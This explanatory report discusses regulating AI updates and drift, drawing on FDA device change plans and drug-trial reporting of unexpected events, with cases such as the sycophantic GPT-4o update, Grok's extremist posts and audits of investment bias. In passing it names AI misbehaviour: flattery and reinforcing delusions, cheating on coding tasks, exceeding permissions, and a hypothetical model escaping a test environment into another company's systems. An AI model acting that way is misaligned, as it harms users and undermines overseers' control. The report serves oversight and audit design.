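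Releasing a version that failed the criterion would deviate from the plan, and the FDA would generally consider the device adulterated and misbranded. Those are legal grounds for seizing it or seeking a court order, so the criterion has more force than a limit that an AI vendor sets and checks for itself.

The guidance recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the last modified version. This would expose slow changes like those in the hiring tool that treated women slightly worse after every retraining. The statute similarly bars a company from using a version changed under a plan as the predicate, the existing device to which it claims its competing product is equivalent. The FDA's guidance says the company can use that version once the agency has cleared it in a later submission.

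#### What a plan does not cover

In the FDA's example, the maker of the feeding-tube software also trains it to recognize a collapsed lung. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but the maker needs a new submission because the plan did not mention that function. In another example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it as planned, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. This change in method also requires a new submission.

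The example closest to novel behavior is a patient monitor that sounds an alarm when someone's condition becomes unstable. The maker retrains it as planned and finds that its sensitivity and false alarm rate have not changed. But the new version can also predict instability before it begins, which nobody had planned. The maker needs a new submission because it wants to advertise this ability.

In that case, the maker files a submission because it wants to change the approved use, and the guidance does not address a maker that notices the ability but doesn't disclose it. A trigger for novel behavior would apply when the behavior is discovered. The difference may not matter much for the monitor, since a company has a commercial reason to announce that its device can predict a crisis, but a developer that found its chatbot had become better at planning cyberattacks would have no such reason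 to disclose it.

Plans also deal mainly with one maker's product. The FDA's guidance asks makers to consider whether they need to test a device with equipment that supplies its inputs or uses its outputs. A maker that ran such tests might have caught the problem in CERRE's hospital before releasing the update. But the maker would need the other vendors' cooperation, and it may not know which products a hospital has connected.

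#### Retraining that fails by chance

Retraining the same model on the same data can produce either a good version or a useless one, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, measured how often this happens. They tested 36 combinations of a language model and an amount of training data, using each one 59 times to train a detector of made-up answers. A run failed if the detector scored below 0.70 on a scale where guessing scores 0.50. One combination had an average score of 0.88, but 12 of its 59 runs failed, and several of them scored close to guessing.

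If a device maker tests every version, as the FDA recommends, it should catch a failed run before patients are exposed to it. A regulator might still want to know the failure rate before approving a plan that allows years of updates, because a procedure that fails one time in five is fragile. Choi and colleagues propose that developers state an upper bound on the failure rate in advance. To be 90 percent confident that a procedure fails no more than one time in ten, a developer needs at least 22 runs without a failure, since the chance of 22 straight successes at a 10 percent failure rate is 0.9^22, or just under 10 percent.

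A full set of 59 runs is practical for small models, where it took between 7 minutes and 2.6 hours depending on the model. It is impractical for a frontier model whose pre-training takes months. A developer could still do it for the short fine-tuning runs that customers order, which can also produce emergent misalignment.

A training procedure that works reliably on one dataset can fail on another. One procedure never failed in its 59 original runs, but it failed in 20 of 29 when Choi and colleagues applied it to detecting made-up answers in dialogue. The FDA's guidance allows plans that let a device adapt separately at each hospital, but because of this risk, each hospital's data may need its own tests.

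Regulators seem committed to the general approach. The FDA meant to finalize guidance on change plans for all medical devices, not just AI, according to its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. An international forum of device regulators has also finalized a document on how other agencies could adopt such plans, according to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

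### Monitoring AI devices after sale

A device can get worse without an update, for instance when a hospital buys a new scanner or begins to treat older patients. The FDA's 2024 guidance on change plans mentions drift in the data as a possible reason to retrain. The FDA also asks makers how they will notice a decline in performance among particular groups of patients, how they will track misdiagnoses that do not qualify as adverse events, and whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version. Makers propose their own answers, and the guidance is not binding.

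In September 2025 the agency invited public comment on a broader question, how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response. On August 18, 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. It asked for views on assessing risk, evaluating devices before sale and monitoring them afterward. Both are requests for advice and impose no duty to watch for drift.

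The FDA's discussion paper would assess risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business federation, supports the general approach. Neither measure depends on novelty, so a system that orders drugs by itself would score high on both even if it behaved as its maker predicted, and a chatbot that explains a test result in an odd new way would score low.

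The agency received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that American and British officials have also discussed rules better suited to these products. So the agency has yet to settle how to supervise the products most like a general-purpose chatbot, even though it has perhaps the most practical experience of approving AI updates.

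### Unexpected effects in drug trials

Before a new drug goes on sale, its maker tests it on people in clinical trials. The company or institution responsible for a trial, called the sponsor, gives the doctors who run it an investigator's brochure, which sets out the known risks. Under the rule in eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, the sponsor must report an event to the FDA and to all doctors testing the drug if it meets three conditions:

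- It is unexpected, meaning that the brochure does not list it, or does not list it "at the specificity or severity that has been observed".
- It is serious, meaning that it causes death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect. Other important medical events can also count if a doctor may have to intervene to prevent one of these outcomes.
- There is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it, meaning some evidence of a causal link.

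The sponsor has 15 calendar days to report after it determines that the event qualifies. If the event was fatal or life-threatening, the limit is seven days from when the sponsor first received the information. The shorter deadline is harder to postpone because it doesn't depend on how long the sponsor takes to decide.

In the regulation's examples, the death of liver tissue is unexpected if the brochure lists only hepatitis, because tissue death is more severe. A stroke caused by a traveling blood clot is unexpected if the brochure lists only strokes in general, because it is more specific. A sponsor therefore can't cover every possible event with a few broad terms.

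A sponsor also can't defend itself by saying that any pharmacologist would have predicted the problem. An event is still unexpected if the brochure mentions it only as an effect of similar drugs, or as one that might be anticipated from the drug's chemistry. An earlier edition of the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) was more explicit that "unexpected" referred to events nobody had previously observed. The drug rule counts only the expectations written in the brochure, while the White House agreement on AI systems that act "in unexpected ways" doesn't specify whose expectations count.

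#### Evidence that the drug was responsible

Sick people often get sicker, so a bad event in a trial may have nothing to do with the drug. The regulation gives three examples of evidence sufficient to link an event to the drug. A single case is enough if the event is rare and strongly associated with drugs, such as certain severe skin reactions. One or more cases may be enough if the event is rare among the people taking the drug, such as a torn tendon. For common events, the sponsor has to show that the event happens more often among patients who take the drug than in a comparison group.

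A sponsor must also report a clinically important increase in the rate of a serious suspected reaction, even if the brochure already lists that reaction. An AI rule with the same provision would catch a known fault that became far more common after release, which a trigger limited to new kinds of behavior would miss.

A sponsor must also report findings from animal or test-tube studies that suggest a significant risk to people, whoever did the study. By contrast, H.R. 9917, the federal AI Kill Switch bill, exempts everything that happens in structured testing. The drug rule has a much narrower exception for outcomes that a trial is designed to measure, such as deaths in a study of whether a heart drug saves lives. The sponsor reports these as the trial's protocol describes. But if a patient in that study died of an allergic reaction to the drug, the sponsor would have to report the death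 promptly.

Device trials have a similar category, "unanticipated adverse device effects", which doctors must report to sponsors and ethics boards, according to draft FDA guidance.

### A version for AI models

The nearest thing an AI model has to an investigator's brochure is the documentation its developer publishes, such as Anthropic's system cards. A rule modeled on the drug regulation might require a developer to report a model's behavior within 15 days if:

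1. the documentation does not list the behavior, or lists only a milder or vaguer form of it
2. the behavior caused serious harm, or somebody had to step in to prevent such harm
3. some evidence suggests that the model contributed to it

The developer would also have to report a material increase in how often a serious behavior already listed in the documentation occurs. "Serious" would need a definition, which could cover behavior that causes death, injury or large financial losses, enters other people's systems without authorization, or disables safety controls.

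Suppose a model's documentation warns of factual errors, cheating on coding tasks and occasional attempts to exceed its permissions. The rule would then work like this:

| Behavior | Unlisted? | Serious? | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model keeps mentioning goblins | Yes | No | No |
| It gives the wrong date for a treaty | No | No | No |
| It cheats on a coding task | No | Rarely | Only if a serious form is new or has become much more common |
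| It leaves a test environment and enters another company's systems | Yes, at this severity | Yes | Yes |
| It gives a customer's users dangerous medical advice after fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, if somebody is badly hurt or narrowly escapes | Yes, if evidence links the advice to the harm |

These results are mostly sensible. The rule ignores odd but harmless behavior, which a trigger for untrained behavior would catch, and it avoids large numbers of reports about ordinary mistakes. The rule also doesn't depend on whether training rewarded the behavior.

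Some links between a model and an event would be easier to establish than in medicine, because a developer can send a stored prompt to a model 1,000 times, remove the system prompt, or try an earlier version. A doctor can't give the same patient the same first dose twice. These tests require logs and a copy of the old model, which the law might have to make developers keep. It is much harder to show that a chatbot's answer led a person to do something dangerous, because the developer can't test what the same person would have done without it.

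The list itself is likely to cause more trouble. Doctors have agreed names for diseases, and they can usually tell whether liver failure is a more severe form of something in the brochure. AI developers have no such vocabulary, so they could disagree about whether deleting a customer's database is a more severe form of "exceeding permissions" or just an instance of it. The regulator would need to publish standard terms and examples, and keep adding to them. Without them, developers would have an incentive to list everything as known.

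### How well the comparison holds

A drug's active ingredient stays the same unless the manufacturer changes it. For some types of application, a product with a new active ingredient is legally a different drug, and the company can't introduce it as a change to the old one. An AI company can replace the model behind a service overnight and keep the name. The developer would therefore have to specify which version a list of known behaviors describes, and test again before applying the list to a new version. Even an unchanged drug can have effects its maker didn't expect, because patients differ and take other medicines, and the brochure rule exists for drugs that nobody fully understands yet.

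The comparison is weaker for planned changes. A change control plan works for the X-ray software because the device does one task and a radiologist can check whether the tube is in the right place. A general-purpose model does many tasks, so no single measure such as sensitivity covers them all. Its developer could write a partial plan, for example that no update may lower the share of dangerous chemistry requests the model refuses. But an update might pass that test and still make the model worse at protecting passwords, which the plan did not mention. Plans like the FDA's are better suited to narrow products, such as the hiring tool.

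Drugs also go through trials before sale, with consenting patients, control groups and doctors who have to report what they see. But a trial can miss rare reactions. If none of 3,000 patients has a certain reaction, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000, by a statistical rule of thumb that divides three by the number of patients. So drug makers also have to report problems after approval, under separate rules.

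The same arithmetic applies to AI. A behavior that never appeared in 100,000 test conversations could still occur three times in every 100,000, or 300 times a day on a service that handles 10 million conversations daily. But a chatbot's users have no duty to report what they notice and may not realize anything went wrong. If a customer downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own computers, the developer may never hear about problems. An AI version of the rule would need to give users and customers a way to report problems and require developers to look for them.

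Someone who favors the rule can reply that the definition of "unexpected" depends on a written list of known effects, not on a single intended use, a fixed product or a completed trial. A general-purpose model can have such a list even though it can't have an approval file that covers every use. CERRE is right that these models lack the assessed baseline that the EU's test for substantial modifications relies on. That is an objection to copying the rules on planned changes, but it doesn't apply to the rule on unexpected effects.

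This reply is persuasive if the list is reasonably complete and precise. The drug regulation gives sponsors some reason to make it so. If a trial has no brochure, the sponsor must compare the event with the risk information elsewhere in its application. An AI law could go further and treat any serious behavior as unexpected if the developer had published nothing about it. A developer that documented little would then have more to report than one that had tested its model thoroughly and described the results.

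## Drift: when a model stops behaving as it did when audited

Drift is a change in how a deployed model or system behaves compared with its earlier behavior, which is usually recorded as answers to a fixed set of questions. Detecting it doesn't require knowing how the developer trained the model or what the developer intended. A comparison of old and new answers shows that something has changed, but somebody still has to judge whether the change matters and whether it is an improvement.

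### Five causes of drift

| Cause | Do the weights change? | Who could notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Version drift: the model keeps its name and is supposedly the same, but behaves differently | Not according to the provider | The provider, or a customer who repeats old tests |
| Product drift: the provider replaces, redirects or retires the model | Yes, because a different model answers | Customers who read the provider's announcements or repeat old tests |
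| Changed prompts, settings or safeguards | No | Whoever made the change; users see only its effects |
| Changed users or inputs | No | An operator that keeps logs and looks at them |
| Memory or context that builds up during use | No | The user, or an operator that can read the agent's notes |

The categories overlap, since Facchini counts a provider's changes to its own filters and default settings as version drift.

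Version drift can be accidental. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse or inconsistent answers. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the problem first looked like normal variation, but the company traced it to three bugs in the infrastructure that ran the models. The bugs were intermittent, so a customer who repeated an old test once could easily have missed them.

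Drift is easier to date when a provider announces that it has replaced one model with another. On October 8, 2026, Google announced in its changelog that requests for gemini-3.7-flash now went to gemini-3.8-flash. The old name still worked, so a company that didn't read the changelog could keep using it without knowing that a different model was answering.

Changes to prompts and settings may affect only some of a model's users. InfoQ reports that the three changes behind the Claude Code complaints of 2026 each affected a different share of traffic on its own schedule, so users described very different symptoms. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* adds that the API, which other companies' software uses to call the models, was unaffected. An auditor who tested the model through the API would have found no drift.

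Switching a setting can also expose a change that training made earlier. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small model that could reason in writing before it answered. The training data was medical advice, and the share of it that was subtly harmful varied. With reasoning off, the model's behavior got steadily worse as the harmful share rose, but with reasoning on, a version trained on three-quarters harmful advice behaved like one trained only on correct advice. An operator that turned reasoning off to save money might therefore see drift long after the training that caused it.

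In CERRE's hospital example, changed inputs caused the problem with the alarm system. Context can similarly change a model's behavior within a single conversation. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable chatbot behavior, includes 229 conversations in which the first violation came after the first reply. A baseline made up only of first replies would miss all of these violations. An agent that keeps notes between tasks can change in the same way over months.

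### Changed behavior or lost capability

Drift in language models became widely known through *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One test was to identify which of 1,000 numbers were prime, and half of them were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84 percent to 51 percent, about what guessing would achieve, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50 percent to 76 percent.

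The prompt told the models to think step by step. The March version of GPT-4 did so, and its answers averaged 638 characters. The June version averaged about four, enough for a yes or no. Without the instruction, the March version scored only 60 percent, so most of its advantage over the June version came from writing out the steps. The instruction made almost no difference to the June version, which classified nearly every number as composite.

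Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, had objected to an earlier version of the study, which tested the model only on prime numbers. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". On a test of only primes, this change looked like a collapse in mathematical skill. They argued that a model acquires its capabilities mainly in pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat often, whereas companies regularly fine-tune models, which changes how they behave. In their view, the study showed a change in behavior but no loss of capability.

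The revised study included composite numbers and still found a large fall. The two groups chose their composites differently, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with small factors, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites in their range, many of which are even or end in five and so are easy to recognize. But the revised result is still compatible with the objection, because a model that has stopped writing out its steps may still be able to do so with a different prompt. Zou told Scientific American that it was very hard to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

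A trigger therefore has to specify whether it covers capability or behavior. Testers measure capability by trying many prompts and looking for the best result the model can produce. This suits a risk like cyberattacks, since attackers will also try many prompts. They measure behavior by keeping the prompts fixed and recording what the model usually does, which suits a hiring tool because applicants get the tool's default decision and can't try a better prompt.

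In another of the 2023 tests, the June version of GPT-4 tended to add ordinary text around its computer code, so the output would no longer run unedited. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct. A programmer could delete the extra text in seconds, but an automatic system that ran the output directly would break. The added text might well set off a behavior trigger but not a capability trigger.

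### An investment audit repeated after a year

Chen and colleagues compared two versions that OpenAI had labeled with different dates. Facchini also tested whether one dated version stays the same. Facchini's prompt told a model that it was an experienced venture capitalist, described a start-up and its founder, and asked whether to invest and how much. The founders differed in gender, origin (indicated only by their names) and university. Half had studied at Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the rest at less prestigious universities in the same three countries.

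One complete test of a model on one pitch took 5,400 calls. Facchini ran the tests on September 14, 2025, again exactly a year later, and a third time in October 2026, making 248,400 calls in total to models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic. The first two rounds used the same prompts, character for character.

Every model gave more money to founders from elite universities. The table shows this premium for the four models in the first round and for the successors their providers offered a year later. Each figure is the gap between the average investments in the two groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the amounts vary. The gap in euros is in brackets.

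| Model tested in September 2025 | What happened to it | Premium in 2025 | Successor's premium in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-4.1 | Still available; shutdown set for January 14, 2027 | 0.47 (€16,950) | 0.34 (€24,987) |
| Google's gemini-2.0-flash | Shut down on June 1, 2026 | 0.42 (€32,141) | 0.41 (€21,051) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Withdrawn on May 14, 2026 from the hosting service that Facchini had used | 0.24 (€31,421) | 0.77 (€75,055) |
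| Mistral's mistral-large-2411 | Retired on May 31, 2026 | 0.23 (€24,084) | 0.51 (€19,691) |

The two measures of the premium can move in opposite directions. Mistral's standardized premium more than doubled while the gap in euros shrank, because the new model's investments varied much less overall. Mistral's successor could therefore need a new audit under a rule that limited the standardized premium, but would not under one that limited the gap in euros.

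DeepSeek's bias toward elite founders shifted largely from how much it invested to whether it invested at all. The old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave them about €30,000 more when it did invest. The new one funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who looked only at the amounts that funded founders received would have recorded an improvement.

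#### The model that kept its name

Facchini could retest only OpenAI's gpt-4.1 under its old name. The model's elite premium fell from 0.47 to 0.37. Its 0.30 premium for founders with French names over those with White American names disappeared. Its penalty for having studied in China instead of the United States shrank by 60 percent.

The overall pattern is stronger evidence of a change than any one of these figures. If nothing had changed, a joint test of nine effects would give a result this extreme by chance about once in 200 times. But no single effect passed the strictest test, which corrects for the number of comparisons and treats the 36 founder names, rather than the thousands of calls, as the independent units. Five weeks after the second round, the elite premium was 0.38, almost the same as in that round, so its fall over the year is less likely to be ordinary variation between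 runs.

Other models were less steady. Over the same five weeks, the premium of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88, though the model's name stayed the same. Facchini repeated each test only once, which is not enough to tell a lasting change from noise.

Facchini can't say why gpt-4.1 changed. OpenAI may have altered how it serves the model, which would be version drift, or quietly replaced it, which would be product drift. The answers alone don't show which happened, and the 2025 responses don't include a record of which model produced them. Facchini also formed the main hypotheses after collecting the data from the first two rounds, so those results show whether the theory fits but don't independently test it. Three of the four successor comparisons mix the effect of a new model with that of a year's delay.

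Facchini's results are fairly good evidence that a model's name does not guarantee its behavior, but much weaker evidence of how fast models usually drift, since they come from a single kind of decision. The direction of the bias was very stable. The elite premium was positive in all 16 runs on the original pitch, and a later test of six models on six different pitches found it statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations. An old audit would still have been right in 2026 if it had found only that such models favor elite founders, but not if it had certified a particular size of gap.

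#### How much notice providers give

Facchini also read the providers' documentation and contracts, as they stood on October 29, 2026, to see whether customers would learn of changes in advance.

| Company | Notice it says it gives before retiring a generally available model | What happened to models in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months' notice for gpt-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months' notice for mistral-large-2411 |
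| Google | None stated for stable versions | About 3.5 months' notice for gemini-2.0-flash |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 is still available |
| Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek's model | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | Facchini found only a removal date |

OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. None of the contracts guarantees that a model will stay the same or that the provider will announce changes. Providers promise notice periods in their documentation, which they can edit.

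These periods cover only retirements, so they would not give anyone warning of version drift. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output, but it gives no dates. Anthropic promises that a model with a fixed name will stay the same, but the promise does not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. Facchini recommends identifying the model version in every response and conducting a new audit when the model changes.

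### The same name and a different route

A model name without a date is an even weaker guarantee that the model hasn't changed. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They tested gpt-5-chat-latest in October 2025 and compared the results with another project's tests from August. OpenAI can switch that name to a newer version of the model. Both sets of tests used the same 14 opening prompts. In August, behavior such as flattery and reinforcing delusions was about ten times as common as behavior such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. In October the ratio was reversed, by a similar order of magnitude.

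Kirgis and colleagues also found that models behaved differently on the ChatGPT website than through the API. They had research assistants paste messages into the website by hand, then ran the same scenarios through the API. GPT-4o's harmful behavior was nearly twice as intense through the API, even though OpenAI's documentation presents the API model as the one used on the website. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse on the website. A regulator that recorded its baseline through the API and later tested the website could mistake this difference for drift.

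### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One of them rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

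The updated model had new weights but kept the same name. Results from OpenAI's usual behavior tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its *Model Spec* discouraged sycophantic behavior. A drift trigger based on the same tests would probably not have tripped, because it can only detect changes in what it measures.

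By Sunday, April 27, two days after the release finished, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effects to be subtle. If a rule required developers to report only changes they expected to be significant, the same mistake could leave an update like this unreported.

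### Grok in July 2025

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, xAI updated software that supplied instructions to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. The next day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said the update had brought back old instructions by mistake, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). These included instructions to reply "just like a human", to keep the exchange engaging, and not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". According to xAI, they led Grok to echo extremist posts in the threads it was answering. The company said the fault was "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

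Anyone on X could see the behavior, but only xAI could run the experiments that identified the instructions, so the explanation rests on the company's account. As with Claude Code, a trigger tied to the weights would have missed the episode. A monthly test would probably have missed it too, because the faulty update was live for 16 hours and a test at a random time each month would have had about a 2 percent chance of catching it.

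xAI then published Grok's new system prompt, which let outsiders check for later changes to it. This would not have revealed the next problem. Grok 4, the company's newest model, searched the web when users asked for its surname and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler", according to an xAI statement that Willison (2025) quotes. What had changed was the web. A trigger limited to changes that the company makes would not have covered this, even though xAI then fixed it by editing the prompt.

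### Which version to use as the baseline

A rule on drift has to specify which earlier version to compare the current model with. The options are usually the last release, the last audited version and the version the regulator first approved.

This matters a great deal under the invented city rule for hiring software, which requires a new audit if the tool's recommendation changes on more than 5 percent of 1,000 stored applications. Suppose the tool either shortlists or rejects each applicant. The vendor updates it 20 times, and each update reverses the recommendation on 40 of the stored applications, or 4 percent.

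| Applications that each update reverses | Change from the last release | Change from the first approved version after 20 updates |
|---|---|---|
| A different 40 every time | 4 percent | 80 percent |
| 40 at random every time | 4 percent | About 41 percent |
| The same 40 every time | 4 percent | 0 percent |

If the rule compares each update with the last release, it is never triggered, even when the tool ends up reversing 80 percent of its original recommendations. The random case gives a lower figure because the recommendations on some applications change and later change back. Ordinary maintenance can have this effect, even if the vendor doesn't split up a large change on purpose.

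If the first approved version were the baseline, the rule would raise an alarm after the second update in both the top and middle rows, when about 8 percent of recommendations had changed. It would then raise another at nearly every later comparison, even if the changes had corrected old mistakes. Eventually the regulator would have to accept a new baseline or ignore the alarms.

The last audited version avoids this because each new audit resets the baseline. In the top and middle rows, the city would get an audit after every second update, or ten in all. But ten auditors could each approve a small change and together approve a large one. This is likely if they check only whether the tool is close enough to the version the previous auditor approved, and much less likely if they each test it against a fixed standard, such as equal shortlisting rates for equally qualified men and women.

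The GPT-4o case gives another reason not to rely on the last release as the baseline for comparison. When OpenAI restored the previous version, behavior changed as much as it had in the faulty update, but in the opposite direction. A comparison with the last release would therefore have flagged the repair. If the restored version had been the last audited one, a comparison with it would have found almost no change.

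Comparing a model with its last release is still useful for finding which update caused a problem. A sensible rule would probably base the audit trigger on a comparison with the last audited version, and require each auditor to compare the model with the first approved version as well. The FDA also recommends this second comparison for retrained devices.

A regulator may not be able to rerun whichever version it chooses, because the provider may have retired it. The regulator or auditor therefore needs to store the answers at the time of the audit, along with the exact prompts, the settings, the route and the model version listed in each response. It may need to do this at more than one site because, as Ferrario and Hatherley point out, two copies of what seems to be the same system can behave differently if their local data or update schedules differ.

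## Measuring how far behavior has moved

An auditor who has stored a model's old answers still has to measure how much the new ones differ. The measurement depends on which prompts the auditor chose, how many times they ran each one, and what they count as a difference.

### A definition of divergence

A language model usually picks each token at random, using probabilities it computes, so one prompt can produce many answers. Its behavior on a prompt is therefore a probability distribution over possible answers. Divergence is the distance between the old and new distributions, averaged over a chosen set of prompts.

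A common choice of distance is total variation. For a prompt x, let P(y|x) be the probability that the old version gives the answer y, and Q(y|x) the probability that the new version does. Then:

TV(x) = ½ × the sum over all answers y of |P(y|x) − Q(y|x)|

D = the sum over all chosen prompts x of w(x) × TV(x)

The weights w(x) add up to 1 and reflect how much each prompt counts. TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. A value of 0.2 means that the probability of any answer, or group of answers, has changed by at most 20 percentage points.

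Suppose the prompts are two job applications, and an (invented) hiring tool either shortlists or rejects each one.

| Application | Old chance of shortlisting | New chance of shortlisting | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 percent | 70 percent | ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2 |
| B | 40 percent | 50 percent | ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1 |

With equal weights, the divergence is 0.15. If applications like A make up nine-tenths of the real ones, the auditor might use weights of 0.9 and 0.1, which give 0.19. The equally weighted average shortlisting rate has fallen by only 5 points, from 65 to 60 percent, because the two changes partly cancel. Divergence counts both changes in full, but it doesn't show whether either was an improvement.

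The figure also applies only to this one application. The new version might reject everyone with a long career gap, and D would still be 0.15. An auditor can estimate the average D across real use by drawing prompts from it at random, but a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss a kind of request that makes up one in a million.

If a tool always gives the same answer to the same prompt, each TV is either 0 or 1, and D is the share of prompts whose answer changed. The invented city rule for hiring software uses this measure. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends a similar one for outcomes such as answering, refusing or passing a request to a human. It treats a nonzero value as a reason to inspect the affected requests, not as a failure in itself. Its measure misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same.

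Random variation in a tool's answers makes small samples misleading. Suppose an unchanged tool shortlists a borderline applicant half the time, and the auditor runs the application ten times on each date. The true distance is 0, but the two observed rates will differ by about 18 points on average. The auditor needs many more runs, or a statistical test that allows for chance.

### Methods and the access they need

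| Method | Access needed | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing samples of answers | Answers from both versions | The answers to the chosen prompts have changed |
| Tracking token probabilities | The model's probabilities for the next token | Something in the model, its instructions or its servers has changed |
| Fixed behavioral tests | Answers and a scoring rule | A named behavior has become more or less common |
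| Auditing agents | Answers, and more if the developer allows it | Somebody should test a particular behavior on both versions |
| Comparing internal representations | The weights of both versions | The model processes the prompts differently |

#### Comparing samples of answers

Total variation doesn't work well on long answers. A model rarely writes the same long answer twice, so two samples from one model might have no answers in common and appear to be at a distance of 1. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character. They averaged this similarity among the old answers, among the new answers, and between the old and the new. If answers are more similar within each group than between the groups, the model has probably changed. To see whether chance could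 explain the difference, an auditor can shuffle the "old" and "new" labels many times and check how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones.

The test had a median 77.4 percent chance of detecting changes such as less precise weights or a hidden watermark when it used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used it to audit 31 commercial endpoints (addresses through which software reaches a model) for less than a dollar each. Nine companies were using these endpoints to serve four of Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run the originals themselves for comparison. Eleven endpoints gave detectably different answers, and some were further from Meta's original than an entirely different model would have been.

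A large distance did not always mean a large loss of quality. On a set of coding problems, the distance between two versions explained only about 39 percent of the variation in the gap between their scores. In one comparison, both versions were nearly always wrong, one because it wrote faulty code and the other because it wrote nonsense.

If a model's weights are secret, an outsider has to compare its current answers with its earlier ones. Some tests need fewer queries to the service but more access. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that uses one answer per prompt from the service, but typically 100 per prompt from a trusted copy of the model whose probabilities the auditor can read.

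#### Tracking token probabilities

Some services return the model's probabilities for the most likely next tokens along with its answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded these probabilities. The probabilities vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, partly because servers process several users' requests together, so the researchers compared averages over repeated requests. On small open models, they could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking a model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

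The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to share details and two did not reply, so most of these cases remain unconfirmed. The method can't distinguish a new model from a new server, and one suspected change was probably a superficial difference in how the software divided text into tokens. The method also can't be used on most models, because it needs probabilities, and only 23 percent of the endpoints they reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

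*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes without access to probabilities, using prompts on which two possible next tokens are almost exactly tied. Even with the model's randomness set to its minimum, both tokens turn up in repeated runs. The slightest change to the weights can break the tie, so that only one appears. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, using up to five such prompts for each, and found lasting changes at eight. A public changelog directly confirmed one of these changes, showing that the provider Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one.

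Using these prompts is a cheap way to detect that a provider has changed something. But the researchers deliberately chose prompts with unstable answers, so a change in those answers doesn't show how much ordinary answers have changed.

#### Fixed behavioral tests

A fixed test uses stored prompts and a scoring rule to produce a rate, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes that companies keep a small set of such tests unchanged and run it whenever they change the model, the prompt templates or the documents that the system uses. The tests check for new factual errors, weaker refusals, leaks of sensitive data and worse bias, but allow harmless rewording. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) scores each answer for the behavior in question and checks whether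 the scores have shifted by more than a stated tolerance.

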